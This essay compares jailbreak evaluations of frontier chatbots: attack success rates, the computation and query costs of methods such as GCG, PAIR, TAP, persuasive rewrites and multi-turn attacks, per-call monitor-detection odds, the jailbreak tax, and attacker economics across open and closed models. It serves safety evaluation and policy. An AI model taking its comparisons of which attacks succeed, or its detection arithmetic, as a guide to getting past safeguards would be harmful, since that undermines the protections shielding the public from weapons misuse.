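The dollar cost of an attack changes whenever a company changes its prices. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) count arithmetic operations instead. They run an attack on many requests, with a limit on the number of queries, and record the share of requests that succeed and the average computation per request. They then raise the limit one query at a time to plot a curve of risk against computation. One summary of the curve is the computation an attacker needs to reach a 50% success rate.

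Suppose that half the harmful requests succeed within ten queries on each of two models, but the successes come on the second query with one model and on the eighth with the other. The usual attack success rate is 50% for both. If each query takes one unit of computation, an attacker reaches 50% after two units per request on one model and eight on the other. Reporting this computation is more informative than reporting the success rate alone, at least for models whose size is public. Outsiders can only guess how many operations a commercial chatbot performs. A larger model also uses more operations for each reply, so it can look more robust without being any harder to jailbreak.

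Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, count calls to the target because each call gives the company another chance to notice the attack. A failed attack scores zero, and a successful one scores

1 − 0.2(*K*/*N*)²,

where *K* is the number of calls after the first and *N* is the maximum allowed. They tested three small open models. The gradient search GCG had success rates of 46% to 54%, which fell to between 39% and 45% after the discount. A one-step persuasive prompt lost nothing.

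PAIR, which rewrites a prompt after each refusal, lost a fifth of its score on all three models, the largest reduction the formula allows. Menon and Cheng ran all 20 rounds for every request, so the reduction reflects their set-up rather than how quickly PAIR succeeded. In the original PAIR experiments, most successes came on the first or second attempt. The treatment of GCG is also questionable, because GCG runs on the attacker's own copy of a model, where no company can monitor it.

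The discount is too small for a monitored service in any case. A jailbreak that takes the maximum number of calls still scores 0.8. If a monitor has an independent 1% chance of flagging each call, an attacker has an 8% chance of making 250 calls undetected. Reporting the number of calls directly would let readers apply the *c*/*p* rule or their own detection rate.

### Why other tests disagree

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) found hundreds of jailbreaks for Fable 5, the model that FAR.AI could not break. Franco's team at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence attacked Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests, using an open model with its refusals removed to write the adaptive attacks. Five models from different companies judged the results, and at least four had to agree that a reply was harmful.

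| Share of attempts that succeeded | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching search (TAP) | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One persuasive rewrite | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| These two methods combined | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Static disguises and templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | – |
| Branching search, counting only attempts that drew a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |

The fourth row helps explain FAR.AI's result. Static attacks hardly ever worked on Fable 5 or Opus 4.8, and FAR.AI used only static attacks. FAR.AI also required one technique to succeed on three quarters of a domain's requests, while Franco counted a success on any single request. Prompts written for individual requests can succeed on one request in 20 even if a model has no universal jailbreak.

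The subjects differed too. Franco's categories include misinformation and psychological manipulation, which the weapons and hacking filters Anthropic describes do not cover. Fable 5 did worst on misinformation, where 21.7% of attempts succeeded. The rate was only 0.28% for cybersecurity requests, which fits FAR.AI's finding that Fable 5's defences against hacking requests were strong.

Some of Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 came from replying less often: it replied to only 56% of the attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. When Franco counted only the attempts that drew a reply, the branching search worked almost equally well on both. Fable 5.1's poor result is less certain, because Franco used a newer attacker model against it. Still, that attacker would have to be much better at persuasion to account for the jump from 0.4% to 7.6% by itself.

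Testing a conversation can also give a different result from testing a single message. Cisco's *proprietary problems* covers 15 models, on which attacks succeeded 2% to 65% of the time with single messages and 8% to 88% of the time in conversations. The rate rose from 2.2% to 11.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4, but it was lower in conversations for all three of Amazon's Nova models. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that Cisco's researchers had needed no more than five turns to get information about biological weapons from major chatbots. Neither result shows that the techniques would reach FAR.AI's 75% threshold.

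Cisco also found that attack conversations succeeded 45 percentage points less often when Grok 4.1 Fast had reasoning switched on. FAR.AI ran both Grok models at their highest reasoning setting, so it may overestimate the price of a jailbreak when customers choose a faster setting.

Bot Mutiny's *GAO* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office obtained feasible plans for a bombing or an attack on the power grid from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each took under 12 hours, or less than $600 of labour at a hypothetical $50 an hour. The investigators needed one usable plan from each chatbot, rather than a technique that worked on 54 of 72 requests, and they tested the versions available that spring. Their result is therefore more relevant than FAR.AI's bound to an attacker who wants a single plan.

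Even the order of the companies can change. In F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, an index of resistance to common attacks, Grok 4.7 scores 93.31 and Claude Opus 5 scores 93.05. But FAR.AI tested different models, and F5's index does not measure the cost of a universal jailbreak. The quarter-point gap is also too small to mean much, so this is weak evidence that SpaceXAI has caught up.

### What a jailbreak is worth

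An attacker gains little from a cheap jailbreak if it makes the model's answers wrong. Nikolić and colleagues named this loss of accuracy in *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025). Because instructions for a weapon are hard to check, they trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, then jailbroke the models. Accuracy in mathematics fell by up to 92%.

Zhu and colleagues came to a different conclusion in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026). Timm and colleagues summarise the finding as a loss of capability that disappears as models become more capable, and argue that companies can't rely on this loss for safety. The two results are compatible, because a jailbreak that makes a model write in code uses up some of its attention, and a stronger model probably has more to spare. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 only partly fit this explanation. The model was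 strong for its time, but one attack still cut its accuracy on science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%. The loss seems to depend on the attack as well as the model.

FAR.AI required answers detailed enough for an expert to check but did not have experts check them. Its count for Grok therefore includes an unknown number of jailbreaks that produce confident but wrong answers. A novice may not recognise the mistakes, while a trained chemist could discard those answers and ask again, so the same jailbreak is more useful to the chemist, who needs it less.

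How much the loss matters also depends on what the attacker can get elsewhere. Suppose a freely available model with no working safeguards answers half of her questions correctly. Jailbreaking a better model is worth some money if it still answers 74% correctly, but not if the jailbreak reduces its accuracy to 32%. If the tax really has disappeared for the newest models, a jailbreak gives the attacker the full benefit of using them instead of the free one.

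### When the attacker can go elsewhere

FAR.AI expects attackers to try other models after a refusal, and concludes that security depends heavily on the weakest frontier models available to them. The invented prices below show how this limits what one company can achieve alone.

| Invented case | Value of the answers to the attacker | Price of a jailbreak | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly guarded flagship | $5,000 | $14,200 | none |
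| Weakly guarded flagship | $4,500 | $58 | $4,442 |
| Open model | $2,000 | $5 | $1,995 |

She chooses the weakly guarded flagship. If the leading company makes its model ten times harder to break, her choice and her gain stay the same. If the second company catches up with the leader's safeguards, she moves to the open model and her gain falls by $2,447. The next dollar spent on safety therefore does more good at the second company. The least guarded model sets the level of security only for tasks it can perform well, so the leader's filters still matter when its model can do something the others can't. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at Harvard, expects that if a major misuse incident happens soon, it will almost certainly involve a system without state-of-the-art safeguards.

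Filters on hosted models don't prevent misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Davies said in December 2025 that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. FAR.AI itself used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, to write the harmful requests and collect sample answers for its judge. It used other open models to rate the requests because commercial ones often refused. *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's evaluation of the same DeepSeek model, notes that once someone shares a bypass for an open-weight model, it keeps working indefinitely.

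An open model can undercut a filter once it is good enough for the attacker's task, even if the best closed models are more capable. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, researchers say China's open-weight models are closing the capability gap with the United States. As the gap narrows, fewer tasks will require jailbreaking a well-guarded model, so the $14,200 bound will apply to a smaller part of the problem. Open-weight models show the same weakness when they act as agents. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that they did worst in tests by the security company Gray Swan.

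### A minimum for every company

If attackers can switch to another company's model, excellent filters at one company are less useful than adequate filters at all of them. For this reason, FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the leaderboard. Under version 1.0, no known or easily found combination of the 67 techniques should reliably get a model to give practical help with the five kinds of attack. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fail the standard. A model that passes can still be insecure, since the standard doesn't cover adaptive attacks or other kinds of harm.

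Timm and colleagues consider the standard affordable because other companies already use the defences it requires. They recommend monitoring the model's private reasoning and internal activations, filtering inputs and outputs separately, and training models not to let users override safety rules. They also want companies to test attack techniques in combination, which may be the most useful advice for a developer that has been patching them one at a time. FAR.AI suggests that governments could make the standard a condition for buying AI products.

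Copying a list of defences may take longer than expected. Anthropic and OpenAI introduced their layered systems in May and July 2025, so the two unbroken models' defences had been repeatedly tested and repaired for more than a year. Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, was fairly pessimistic about such defences until recently, according to The Cognitive Revolution.

Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, replied that nobody should treat the results as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because jailbreaks differ in severity. He is right that FAR.AI neither ranked the jailbreaks by severity nor checked whether the answers were correct. But all the requests concerned weapons or cyberattacks, and each technique had to work on dozens of them, so the 249 jailbreaks can't all be trivial. SpaceXAI did not respond to a journalist's request for comment.

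Both companies have since released newer models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that one attempt at a jailbreak succeeds.

| Gray Swan's results, November 2026 | Chemical weapons | Attempts per success | Biological weapons | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 71 | 2.9% | 34 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 43 | 3.3% | 30 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 18 | 6.2% | 16 |

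OpenAI is still ahead of Google, but only by a factor of two to four, much less than the gap in FAR.AI's prices. Part of the difference comes from FAR.AI's threshold, which counts a jailbreak only if it works on at least 54 of 72 requests, so a modest difference in success rate can decide whether it counts. If each request is independent, a technique that works 80% of the time has a nearly 90% chance of reaching the threshold, while one that works 60% of the time has a chance below 1%. Gray Swan's attacks also include adaptive ones from its public competitions, so its low but clearly measurable rates for OpenAI's models don't conflict with FAR.AI's zeros.

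A test of the complete product can miss a failure in one layer. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of the model, which rarely refused requests about evading biosecurity screening when OpenAI switched off the separate classifiers. With the classifiers on, the system refused all of them. An outside price test would have found nothing wrong, although the model would rarely have refused anyone who got past the classifiers on this task. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request with the classifiers off.

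Defences also change after release, sometimes without a new model name. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks how models from ten developers respond to the same 542 biology prompts over time. Most results stayed flat between early October and early November, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of harmless prompts to about 57%. A jailbreak price measured before such a change may be wrong after it, so the price needs a date as well as a model name.
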